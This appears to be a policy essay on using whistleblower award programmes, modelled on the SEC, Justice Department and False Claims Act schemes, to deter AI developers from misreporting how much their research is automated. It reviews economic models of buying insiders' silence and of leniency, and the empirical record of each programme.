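Buying silence becomes much harder when several people know. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) considers an award, B, for any employee who reports that their company has secretly agreed on prices with others. Even if the company has paid off every other informed employee, the last one can still report first and collect all of B. This is true of each of the n informed employees, so the company has to give each of them the equivalent of B, or nB in total, even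 if the authorities would only ever pay one award.

If the award is 20 percent of the sanction, silencing five insiders would cost as much as the sanction. Silencing 30 would cost six times as much, or about $5.3 billion on a sanction of $880 million. With a 30 percent award, silencing four or more insiders would cost more than the sanction. With a 10 percent award, it would take at least 11.

These sums assume that every insider would report unless paid. If q is 2 percent, on average fewer than one of the 30 would need to be paid to stay quiet. But the developer would have to find any such insider, and each explicit offer to the wrong colleague creates a new risk because the offer is itself evidence of a lie. The developer may also be able to buy silence for less than the award, because an insider's net gain from reporting is the award minus whatever they expect to lose by it. An engineer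 who would receive $20 million but expects to lose $15 million in future earnings might settle for a little over $5 million.

A company could not ask a court to enforce an agreement to hide a violation, so it would do better to pay the employee a recurring bonus and stop if the employee talks. Aubert and colleagues work out how large the bonus must be. If a dollar a year from now is worth 95 cents today, an employee who will never leave would forgo a $20 million award in return for $1 million a year. If the employee has a 20 percent chance each year of leaving and losing access to the evidence, the bonus rises to $4.8 million. High turnover therefore makes silence more expensive, and AI companies compete hard for each other's staff. Beri and Baker cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

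Companies may be able to discourage whistleblowing by giving employees stock options, without explicitly paying for silence. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it loses value when a scandal drives the share price down. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies accused of misreporting their finances gave ordinary employees more options while the misreporting was going on than similar companies did. Fortune (2017) put the difference at 14 percent, in records from 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

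In a published discussion of the article, Sloan (2016) called this evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. A company with an inflated share price might grant options for ordinary reasons, such as saving cash. Still, options give employees a reason to keep quiet, whether or not managers intend it. Staff at AI developers often hold large amounts of equity, which gives all of them that reason at the same time, particularly just before they can sell.

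Raising the award makes an employee's silence more expensive, but the award must stay below the sanction. Otherwise, Beri and Baker warn, an insider and the company could arrange a violation for profit. If the sanction were $100 million and the award $120 million, the company could file a false figure, have an engineer report it, pay the sanction, and split the $20 million difference with the engineer.

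The limit on the award is lower when the company keeps its gain from the lie. The company and the insider together then receive the gain (G) plus the award and lose the sanction (F), so they lose money only if the award is less than F − G. With F at $880 million and G at $200 million, the limit is $680 million. A 30 percent award would be $264 million, far below that. If the regulator pays several insiders, the limit applies to their combined awards.

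### Telling fewer people and writing less down

Reducing n, the number of insiders who know about a lie, is usually safer for the developer than paying for silence. For example, a sanction of $880 million is just large enough to deter a lie that 30 insiders know about. If only five know, the expected sanction drops from $200 million to $42 million, so a dishonest developer would accept up to $158 million in lost productivity to keep the secret within the smaller group.

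Aubert and colleagues expect companies to respond by restricting information. A company with something to hide may also keep informed employees when replacing them would be more efficient, since each replacement is one more person to pay off. A company can avoid the cost of these distortions by not breaking the law, and in some versions of the paper's model, that saving is enough to make honesty from the start the better choice.

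How far a developer can cut n depends on which figure it misreports. Dozens of engineers may need the scheduler logs to run the cluster, so the true compute share is hard to keep within a small group. The filed share is easier to hide because only a few people have to see it. Sending the relevant lines of the report back to the teams that supplied them could raise the number of insiders from five to 30.

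Keeping facts out of writing reduces s instead. If managers give instructions only by voice, an insider may know that a figure is false but be unable to prove it. If s fell from 50 to 10 percent, the sanction needed with 30 insiders would rise from $880 million to $4.4 billion, slightly more than the sanction needed when only five people know.

Companies keep a surprising number of incriminating documents. Aubert and colleagues give the example of the "Lombard" cartel of Austrian banks, which the European Commission punished in 2002. Investigators found hundreds of documents about the cartel, including some that mentioned the need to destroy traces of its meetings. Complicated arrangements are hard to run from memory, and participants may want proof of what the others agreed to. Some European cartel members took such documents home, and the Commission later gained the power to search private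 houses.

Awards give employees a reason to keep evidence, because a tip with a document attached is far more likely to succeed. A developer that automates its research also has less control over what gets written down. It can tell managers to stop using email, but it can't easily run thousands of agents without logs of what they did. Deleting those logs would bring a separate penalty under a scheme like ARI's.

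A guilty company might also defend itself by acting innocent. In one version of Aubert and colleagues' model, employees don't know whether their company is breaking the law and must decide whether to look for evidence. A guilty company may then copy the investments an honest one would make to avoid suspicion. An AI developer might similarly keep a large and visible human review team whose approvals no longer affect anything. Large awards can also hurt honest companies if employees spend working hours searching for violations or stop trusting each other.

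### Lower penalties for voluntary correction

So far the developer has chosen between telling the truth and hiding a lie. A regulator can add a third option by lowering the penalty for a developer that corrects a false filing before anyone exposes it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of such schemes. The authorities save the cost of detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

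With a sanction of $1 billion and 30 insiders, a developer that hides a lie pays $227 million on average. If the regulator charges $220 million for a voluntary correction, executives who have already lied do better by admitting it, and the regulator learns the true figure without an investigation. The discount doesn't make lying worthwhile, because the $220 million charge is still more than the $200 million the lie brings in.

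The same offer fails when few people know the report is false. With five insiders, the expected sanction is only $48 million, so a developer would correct its report only if the regulator charged less than that. The developer could then lie, collect its $200 million, correct the report and keep more than $150 million. Aubert and colleagues reach a similar result for cartels, where reduced fines alone help only if the expected fine is already large.

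They also find that reduced fines and employee awards work better together than separately. A developer that has lied once can still be punished for that lie even if its next filing is true, and it still has to pay 30 people to keep quiet. A reduced fine for confessing lets it stop paying them, and the larger the award, the more it saves by confessing.

Admati and colleagues are much more sceptical of leniency. They argue that a company run for its shareholders will cooperate only if it is profitable, so the authorities have to offer a reduced penalty. But executives can foresee the reduction when they decide whether to break the law, and it lowers the penalty they expect. Admati and colleagues prefer whistleblower programmes and properly audited reports, which raise the chance of detection without lowering the expected penalty.

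Recent US policies offer large discounts for self-reporting. In May 2025 the Justice Department revised its rules to let companies avoid prosecution if they disclose misconduct, cooperate and repair the damage. Under a newer programme for financial crimes, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York promises not to prosecute the company, impose a financial penalty or require an outside monitor. The programme applies even if the media have already reported the misconduct.

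A full waiver of that kind would make false AI filings profitable again. Suppose a developer learns of four out of five tips in time to correct its filing first, and pays nothing when it does. With 30 insiders and F at $1 billion, its expected sanction falls from $227 million to $45 million, which is less than it gains by lying.

Partial discounts carry risks too. In Iwasaki's model, described in *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, another post on the same blog, reductions in a company's sanctions deter its senior executives least when they are somewhere in the middle of the range. One possible reason is that a moderate discount protects the share price, and so the executives' wealth, but is too small to make the company turn them in.

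A developer that corrects a deliberate lie should pay a penalty higher than its gain from the lie and slightly lower than the expected sanction for leaving it uncorrected. If no penalty meets both conditions, detection is too weak for leniency to be safe. Correcting an honest mistake should carry no penalty, but this gives every liar a reason to call the false figure a mistake. An insider's emails or meeting notes may be the only way to distinguish lies from mistakes.

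A discount that is available only until someone else reports also gives people a reason to report first. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) analyses groups of offenders who are treated more leniently the earlier they come forward, and finds that this competition leads to faster detection and stronger deterrence. In a related experiment, *Ordered Leniency*, both mild and strong discounts led participants to report promptly. The participants all played offenders, whereas an engineer with a log has usually done nothing wrong, so the results apply only partly to engineers.

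Executives who suspect that an engineer is about to report have a reason to correct the filing that day, and the engineer has a reason to reach the regulator first. The true figure should come out sooner either way, but the developer often hears of the concern before the regulator does, since half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside the organisation.

Insiders who fear losing the award to a quick correction will skip the internal report, and the company will lose the chance to fix honest errors quietly. Some will also send in weak tips early to secure a claim to the award. The regulator could instead treat the date of a documented internal report as the date of the tip, if the insider contacts the regulator within a fixed period. An engineer could then warn a manager on Monday without losing the award to a correction filed on Tuesday.

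## What the record of SEC awards shows

The SEC, which polices US securities markets, already credits employees for reporting a violation inside the company first. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. In the fiscal year to September 2024, one person received an award of more than $37 million after their persistent internal complaints led their employer to investigate itself and admit wrongdoing.

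The SEC's programme is the closest large precedent for paying AI insiders, because much of it concerns false statements that companies make about themselves. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

### From tip to payment

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC must pay an award when someone voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC actually collects, and if several people qualify, they divide it.

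"Voluntarily" means the person came forward before the authorities asked them about the subject. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) explains that original information can come from "independent knowledge", such as what someone saw at work, or "independent analysis", which may use public documents but must reveal something the public does not generally know. An engineer who had read a developer's scheduler logs would have independent knowledge.

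An award can also depend on whom the whistleblower tells first. In 2025 the SEC refused an award to joint claimants who had given their information to the press before the SEC, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). An AI researcher who talked to a journalist first could lose an award in the same way.

A whistleblower can stay anonymous by submitting the tip through a lawyer, although the SEC must learn their identity before it pays them. The SEC also removes the award percentage, the name of the case and other identifying details from the award orders it publishes.

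The process then has five steps:

1. The SEC investigates and, if it finds a violation, sues or settles.
2. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, its whistleblower office posts a notice of the case online. Anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to apply.
3. Lawyers in that office ask the investigators what the applicant contributed, then recommend an award or a denial.
4. A panel of SEC staff issues a preliminary decision, and the applicant can ask for reconsideration.
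5. The decision becomes final unless a commissioner asks for a further review within 30 days. An applicant who gets nothing can appeal to a federal court.

The SEC posts a notice for every case above the threshold, whether or not a tip contributed, according to its *Claim an Award* page, so whistleblowers or their lawyers have to watch for the notice for their case.

The process from investigation to award takes years. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* quotes SEC figures for fiscal 2020, when the median case took 21.6 months from the opening of an investigation to the filing of charges. Complex financial fraud and company disclosure cases took 34 months on average. A 2022 inspector general's audit found that successful tipsters then waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG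 Says* (2022) reported that the average wait had been nearly four years before late 2019.

On those figures, an insider in a disclosure case might wait about four years for a decision, while the developer submitted 16 quarterly filings. If a dollar a year from now is worth 95 cents today, a $20 million award four years away is worth about $16 million, before any discount for the risk that it never arrives. An AI regulator might move faster if a tip concerned one figure and one log. But a programme that copied the SEC's timetable might not pay its first award until the research described in the filing was obsolete.

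The amount is also uncertain. The SEC raises the percentage for whistleblowers whose information mattered more to the case, who gave investigators extra help or who reported internally first. It lowers the percentage for those who delayed unreasonably, were involved in the wrongdoing or interfered with the company's compliance system. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One whistleblower who had saved investigators a lot of time won an award that year but received no money, because the SEC had not collected any.

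Two rule changes have made the percentage more predictable. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that would come to $5 million or less and none of the three negative factors applies. The presumption covers collected sanctions of up to about $16.7 million, and in fiscal 2024 the SEC applied it in roughly 90 percent of cases of that size. Amendments made in 2022 also bar the SEC from lowering a percentage because the resulting sum looks too large.

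### The figures for 2024 to 2026

The SEC gave awards to more people in fiscal 2026 than in either of the two previous years, while its enforcement shrank. The table draws mainly on *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a comparison of the three years by the law firm WilmerHale.

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Enforcement actions | Money the SEC obtained orders for | People given awards | Total awards |
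|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion after the SEC's adjustments) | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $1.1 billion | 65 | $158 million |

A few large awards account for much of the variation. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024. In April 2026 one whistleblower won more than $50 million, almost a third of that year's total, in a case about a company that had misled investors about one unit's success. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes the order, which names neither the person nor the company. The other 64 recipients in fiscal 2026 averaged about $1.7 million, less than the nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024.

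The timing has been erratic as well. Between 21 April and 15 July 2025 the SEC issued 31 denials in a row, the longest such run in the programme's history. Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025) notes that the next awards came two days after a reporter asked about the gap. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) reports that the SEC had made awards to only 25 people in the fiscal year by 10 August 2026. That year's other 40 recipients must have learned of their awards in its last seven weeks.

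In fiscal 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275, a success rate of about 15 percent. That rate probably makes the programme look harsher than it is, because people can apply for an award in any case listed on the SEC's website. The SEC used its fast-track procedure for the simplest denials 198 times that year. It also barred five people for frivolous claims.

Awards lag behind enforcement, so one bad year may be a poor guide to the next. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, points out that the SEC paid whistleblowers $171 million in fiscal 2025, mostly for awards from earlier years. The SEC's accounts also listed $218 million to $654 million in probable future awards.

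But because of the lag, whistleblowers have also yet to feel the full effect of the recent drop in sanctions. Awards from the SEC's fiscal 2026 cases could not exceed about $330 million, even if tips had led to all the sanctions it obtained that year and it collected them in full. An insider deciding whether to report must therefore guess how vigorously the agency will enforce the law several years from now, possibly under a different administration. An AI regulator could reduce that uncertainty by setting minimum sanctions for proven false filings in advance.

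### Do awards bring useful tips?

The number of tips is a poor measure. The SEC received 12,322 in fiscal 2022, according to Proskauer's *SEC Releases FY 2022 Whistleblower Annual Report*. Phillips & Cohen, a whistleblower law firm, gives about 24,980 for fiscal 2024 and 27,000 for fiscal 2025. That looks like explosive growth, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them the totals are roughly 11,000 and 15,000. (A record of 53,753 for fiscal 2025, which Orrick (2026) quotes, also counts ordinary complaints and referrals.)

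Even excluding those two people's tips, the number of tips rose by more than a third in a year when awards fell by three-quarters. Potential whistleblowers may not have noticed the fall, or may have cared more about other things. The totals don't show which is true, or whether the best-informed insiders stayed away.

Of the 47 whistleblowers who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024, 27 caused the agency to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 contributed significantly to one already under way. About 62 percent were insiders, and most of the awards rested on independent knowledge. Some whistleblowers gave the kind of help an AI regulator would need. In fiscal 2025, for instance, one explained complicated transactions, identified the key witnesses and documents, and helped staff write targeted requests for evidence.

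Award recipients clearly helped the SEC, but it pays only for tips that contribute to a successful case, so the tips it pays for will always look useful. Some recipients would also have reported without an award.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde compared US enforcement actions for false financial reporting that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. The actions dated from 1978 to 2012, and government records of employee allegations showed which ones involved a whistleblower. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that a whistleblower's involvement was associated with about $93 million more in penalties for the company, $56 million more for its employees and 27 more months in prison for executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner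 when a whistleblower was involved.

The main weakness is that employees may be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The study adjusts for measurable features of each case, but not for everything an employee knew. The SEC also did not make its first award under Dodd-Frank until 2012. The study is therefore evidence that informed employees strengthen a case, which would raise s, the chance of proving a violation after a tip, in the earlier calculation. It does not show that paying employees brings more of them forward.

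### Do awards deter false reporting?

To measure deterrence, researchers have to estimate how much fraud would have occurred without the programme. Dodd-Frank made this difficult by covering all listed companies at once.

*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compares companies whose employees had no opportunity to earn a whistleblower reward before 2010 with companies whose employees might already have been able to earn one under state law. Several US states already had false claims acts that reward people for exposing fraud against the state. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, accounting fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state, so Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies. After the Act, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the companies newly exposed to whistleblower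 rewards, relative to the comparison group.

An effect of that size would be useful but modest. If a regulator thinks 30 percent of filings are false, as before, a 12 to 22 percent reduction would leave 23 to 26 percent false. The regulator's confidence in a filing would then start at 74 to 77 percent instead of 70.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The comparison companies were also subject to Dodd-Frank, which may hide part of the effect. Researchers can count only discovered frauds, and a reward programme changes how many are discovered. Companies with state pension funds among their shareholders may also differ from others in ways that affected their behaviour after the financial crisis.

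In *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu studied milder misconduct by measuring abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that it has not yet received in cash, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers have stretched the accounting rules. They found that reporting became less aggressive after the programme began. If the same happened with AI filings, developers would rely less on convenient definitions and on the margin for honest error, where a regulator could seldom prove a lie. However, abnormal accruals are only an indirect sign of manipulation, and they can also change with business conditions. The economy was recovering from a deep recession in those years.

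Both deterrence studies have a limitation that matters more for AI. Listed companies had to hire independent auditors before Dodd-Frank and still do. The studies therefore estimate what rewards add to regular audits, while a regulator hoping to save money would want to know how well rewards work with few audits or none. Auditing also supplies much of what is needed to prove a tip, such as standard definitions and required records. AI developers have no equivalent for their automation figures.

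### Lawyers and secrecy

The most thorough critique of the programme is Alexander Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). The SEC receives far more tips than it can examine closely, and Platt, a law professor, argues that it has in effect handed part of the sorting to private lawyers. These lawyers choose which whistleblowers to represent, write up the evidence and press the SEC to act on it. Since they usually work for a share of the award, they have reason to prefer cases with large sanctions over cases where the public has most to lose. Using records obtained under freedom-of-information law, Platt found that a disproportionate share of the award money went to clients of a fairly small group of lawyers who handle these cases repeatedly, some of them former SEC officials.

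Outsiders can hardly judge how well this arrangement works. The SEC keeps details secret to protect whistleblowers, but this also shields its own choices and the lawyers' conduct from scrutiny. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt 2023) showed that the SEC's fiscal 2022 report omitted facts that every earlier report had included, among them the proportion of awards that went to insiders. The fiscal 2024 report gave that proportion again, but the seven-page fiscal 2025 report omits it, along with the number of people whose tips started an investigation. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak 2026) also describes the latest report as thin on details.

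Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC in 2020 and now leads the federal task force on AI developers, called the whistleblower programme a "critical component" of the agency's efforts to detect wrongdoing, particularly well-hidden fraud. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* quotes him alongside lawyers who warn that smaller awards will discourage senior insiders with proof of major frauds. Those lawyers earn more when awards are larger. Bullock and Arnold (2025) have no such stake. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, they cite the SEC's awards as evidence that governments still need whistleblowers even in a field they already regulate thoroughly.

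Clayton and Platt could both be right, because a programme can expose serious fraud and still favour people with well-connected lawyers. Platt's objection is mainly a warning about design, and it applies with some force to AI. Only a handful of developers would submit filings, so there might be too few cases to support specialist lawyers. A regulator that waited for polished submissions could miss an engineer with a genuine log and no lawyer. The regulator would need technical staff who can read raw evidence. It could also publish yearly figures on tips, examinations, denials and waiting times without identifying anyone.

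### Which AI lies securities law already covers

An insider who can show that a developer exaggerated its automation to investors may qualify for an SEC award, even if the developer is private. US securities fraud law covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones.

The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. Saniger had allegedly raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were completing them by hand. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges and said the true rate of automation was effectively zero. Three months earlier the SEC had settled with Presto Automation, a listed company whose AI took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need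 for human order-takers, but people had to help with the great majority of orders.

These cases resemble a false automation filing in that a company misstated how much work its AI did, and the people doing the rest of the work knew it. But many such cases are too small to produce an award. The SEC did not fine Presto. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over exaggerated AI claims, well below the $1 million threshold for an award. Recent enforcement has also been sparse. By March 2026 the SEC under its current chair, Paul Atkins, had charged only one AI-related fraud case, according to Debevoise, although it had set up a unit for emerging technologies.

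Cases against leading developers could involve much larger sums. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). If a developer told investors in such a filing that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and its managers knew this was false, an insider might have a strong case for an SEC award.

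Securities law is much less helpful when a developer hides automation from an AI regulator. If the company whose AI agents ran 61 percent of its research compute tells the regulator 38 percent but tells investors 61 percent, the investors have heard the truth. The SEC would have no obvious fraud to punish, and the insider would have no award to claim. If the true share is instead 38 percent and the company tells investors 61 percent, they may have paid too much for their shares, which is the harm securities law exists to prevent.

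A lie to a regulator could indirectly become a securities violation. A developer that conceals the lie while assuring investors that it complies with the law may be misleading them about the risk of a sanction. The SEC would have to show that a reasonable investor would consider the omission important. A $100 million sanction would be only 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, so a company of that size could argue that the omission made no difference to investors. That argument would be weaker if the truth would have triggered limits on the company's research.

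Congress could avoid this problem by making the false filing itself the violation, as securities law already does in places. Investment advisers must describe their business to the SEC on Form ADV, and the Investment Advisers Act forbids them to wilfully make untrue statements of important facts in it, even if no client relied on the statements. According to WilmerHale, the SEC conducted two sweeps in fiscal 2026 of firms it accused of filing misleading forms. Under a similar rule for automation filings, the regulator would not have to prove that anyone had lost money.

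The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate and House in 2025, would extend the SEC's model to export controls by paying for tips about breaches. Its sponsors want to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Mainoo and Mukhi (2026), in *Whistleblowing in Focus*, note that the bill expressly makes non-citizens eligible. A programme for AI filings should do the same, since many researchers at US developers come from other countries.

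### The Justice Department's rewards

The US Justice Department's 2024 pilot programme pays whistleblowers who report crimes part of the money or property that a company forfeits. It at first covered bribery, crimes involving financial institutions and fraud on private health insurers. The information must be true and new to the government, and the whistleblower must not have taken part in the crime. Debevoise says that people who could claim under another reward scheme are not eligible.

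In 2026 the department introduced cash rewards for tips on criminal fraud. Companies may respond by rushing their internal investigations so they can report suspected misconduct before a whistleblower does. Experts quoted in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* warn that rushing could lead a company to report something that turns out to be innocent or to miss the worst of what happened.

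The 2024 pilot creates a similar race to report, but favors companies. A company that receives an internal complaint can still expect to avoid prosecution if it reports to the department as soon as it reasonably can, within 120 days at most, and meets the other conditions. This holds even if the whistleblower reported first. The incentive is sensible for an honest company with one dishonest manager. But if executives chose the false figure themselves, it has the same weakness as any full waiver, because they can wait for a complaint before they confess.

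An engineer with proof of a false automation filing would probably gain little from either arrangement. Prosecutors could in principle take the case, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime. But awards under the 2024 pilot come out of forfeited property, which is usually the proceeds of the crime. If a company steals $50 million, a court can identify the money and take it. A developer that understates its automation gains freedom from scrutiny and perhaps several months of faster research. That benefit would be hard to trace to a particular sum of money, and without a forfeiture the engineer would receive nothing.

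## What the record of False Claims Act suits shows

An insider who reports to the SEC or the Justice Department depends on officials to bring a case, but the False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, bring a qui tam suit without them.

Congress passed the Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. In 1986, Congress increased the rewards for relators. Senator Chuck Grassley, who led that reform, also sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

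### How a qui tam suit runs

The Act applies to companies that knowingly claim federal money on false grounds or knowingly fail to pay the government what they owe. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions companies of both kinds, such as contractors that violated cybersecurity requirements and importers that disguised their goods to avoid customs duties. A company that loses in court pays three times the government's loss (treble damages), plus a penalty for each false claim.

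The relator hires a lawyer and files the complaint under seal, so at first only the court and the government know about it. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the suit, though the court can extend the deadline for good cause. If the department joins, its lawyers take the lead and the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent of any recovery.

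If a fraud cost the government $20 million, treble damages would be $60 million. The relator would get $9 million to $15 million if the department joined the suit and $15 million to $18 million if it declined. The larger share compensates for the higher risk. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) reports that few suits reach trial. Companies tend to settle the clear cases, and relators often withdraw the unsuccessful ones.

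The government can also decline to join a suit and later step in to end it. Brook Jackson lost her suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials this way in November 2026. Ventavia, which ran some of the trial sites, hired Jackson as a regional director in September 2020. About two weeks later, she told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the sites were breaking the rules, and Ventavia fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer gave the FDA manipulated data and that the government bought the vaccine because the FDA relied on those data.

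The Justice Department at first declined to join Jackson's suit. It later asked the trial court to dismiss it, arguing that the claims had no merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. The court agreed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Don Willett (*United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, 2026). Jackson's separate retaliation claim also failed because her complaint did not adequately show that the Act protected what she had done or that Ventavia knew about it.

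### Where the money comes from

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, relators filed more than three suits for each of the 401 matters the government opened on its own. The table is based on the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*, which separate the suits the government joined from those it declined to join.

| Period | Qui tam suits filed | Settlements and judgments, suits joined | Settlements and judgments, suits declined | Awards to relators |
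|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 to September 2024 | 16,956 | $50.1 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 1,297 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

Until 2024 the declined suits produced only 10 percent of the money. In 2025 they produced 43 percent, mostly because of two judgments: $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Both companies have appealed, and the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* reports that the relators have not yet received an award. The two relators in the Janssen case sued in 2012, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*. In the 14 years since then, an AI developer that reported quarterly would have submitted 56 filings.

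These figures show that a relator has poor odds if the government declines to join the suit. We cannot infer from them how much the government's help improves those odds, because it presumably joins the suits with the best evidence.

Relators' awards in 2025 came to 6 percent of the money from their suits. The two appeals explain only part of this, because relators also received only 9 percent in the suits the government joined. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) suggests other possible reasons, including disputes over relators' shares and settlements that covered more than the relator had alleged. Since 1986, awards in joined suits have averaged 16 percent, near the bottom of the legal range. An insider at an AI company estimating a future award should probably use a figure close to the legal minimum.

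### Do rewards bring employees forward?

The best-known evidence that employees expose fraud comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and read roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC.

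Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in all other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for differences in industry characteristics. The government pays a large part of the country's medical bills, so an employee who discovers fraud in health care is more likely to be able to bring a qui tam suit. Successful relators in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

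They also found no effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employee whistleblowers at listed companies but offered them no award. This supports paying insiders as well as protecting them, although the data covered only about two years after the Act passed.

The comparison between industries has weaknesses. The percentages imply that the health-care group contained a few dozen frauds at most. Nurses and doctors may also report fraud because it endangers patients, whatever the reward. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show what proportion of all fraud comes to light through employees.

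Other researchers have tested the effect of money more directly by comparing suits before and after appeals-court rulings that changed how much relators could expect to collect. When the expected payment rose, people filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlement. If bigger rewards mainly attracted opportunists, the government should have joined a smaller share. A company might settle a weak suit to avoid legal costs, but the Justice Department has little reason to join one.

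It is harder to say how many weak suits relators bring overall. Leder-Luis cites two papers by Engstrom, from 2012 and 2013, as the main statistical description of the suits and settlements, but notes that they do not measure the law's effects on fraud. The official figures do not give a count of weak suits either, because a declined suit that recovers nothing may have been baseless, or the relator may have run out of money or proof.

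Most relators in health-care cases are insiders. Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers' impact on health care fraud examined* summarises a 2008 medical journal article on 379 cases, in which 75 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they accused. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 relators, 22 of whom were insiders, including nine executives or middle managers. Few of the relators gave money as their main reason for suing, and most of the insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. Many said the suits had damaged their careers, finances or health.

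As Bankhead (2010) notes, all of these relators had won money in suits that the government joined, so relators who lost may have fared worse. Relators may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they had sued for the money. Dyck and colleagues found similar harms in a broader group. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

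### What the suits saved Medicare

Leder-Luis measured how much fraud the suits prevented. The study covers four types of alleged fraud against Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. Whistleblowers had brought dozens of successful suits over these allegations, against hundreds of defendants. For each type, Leder-Luis used spending on similar care that the suits did not affect to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits.

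In the five years after the relators sued, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less than these estimates, even after allowing for treatments that doctors used as substitutes. The settlements came to $1.9 billion, so total savings were about ten times total settlements. The average ratio across the four types was lower, at 6.8, and the ratios varied widely. By comparison, federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on qui tam suits in 2018.

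These were some of the largest successful suits, so a typical suit probably saves much less. Leder-Luis also did not estimate how much fraud there would be without the Act. The $108.5 million leaves out the legal costs of relators and defendants.

The result may not transfer well to AI filings. The Medicare suits could deter many providers that billed the same way, while only a handful of AI developers would submit filings. Researchers could also see the effect in Medicare's payment records, but they would have no comparable public data to show whether developers had become more honest about automation.

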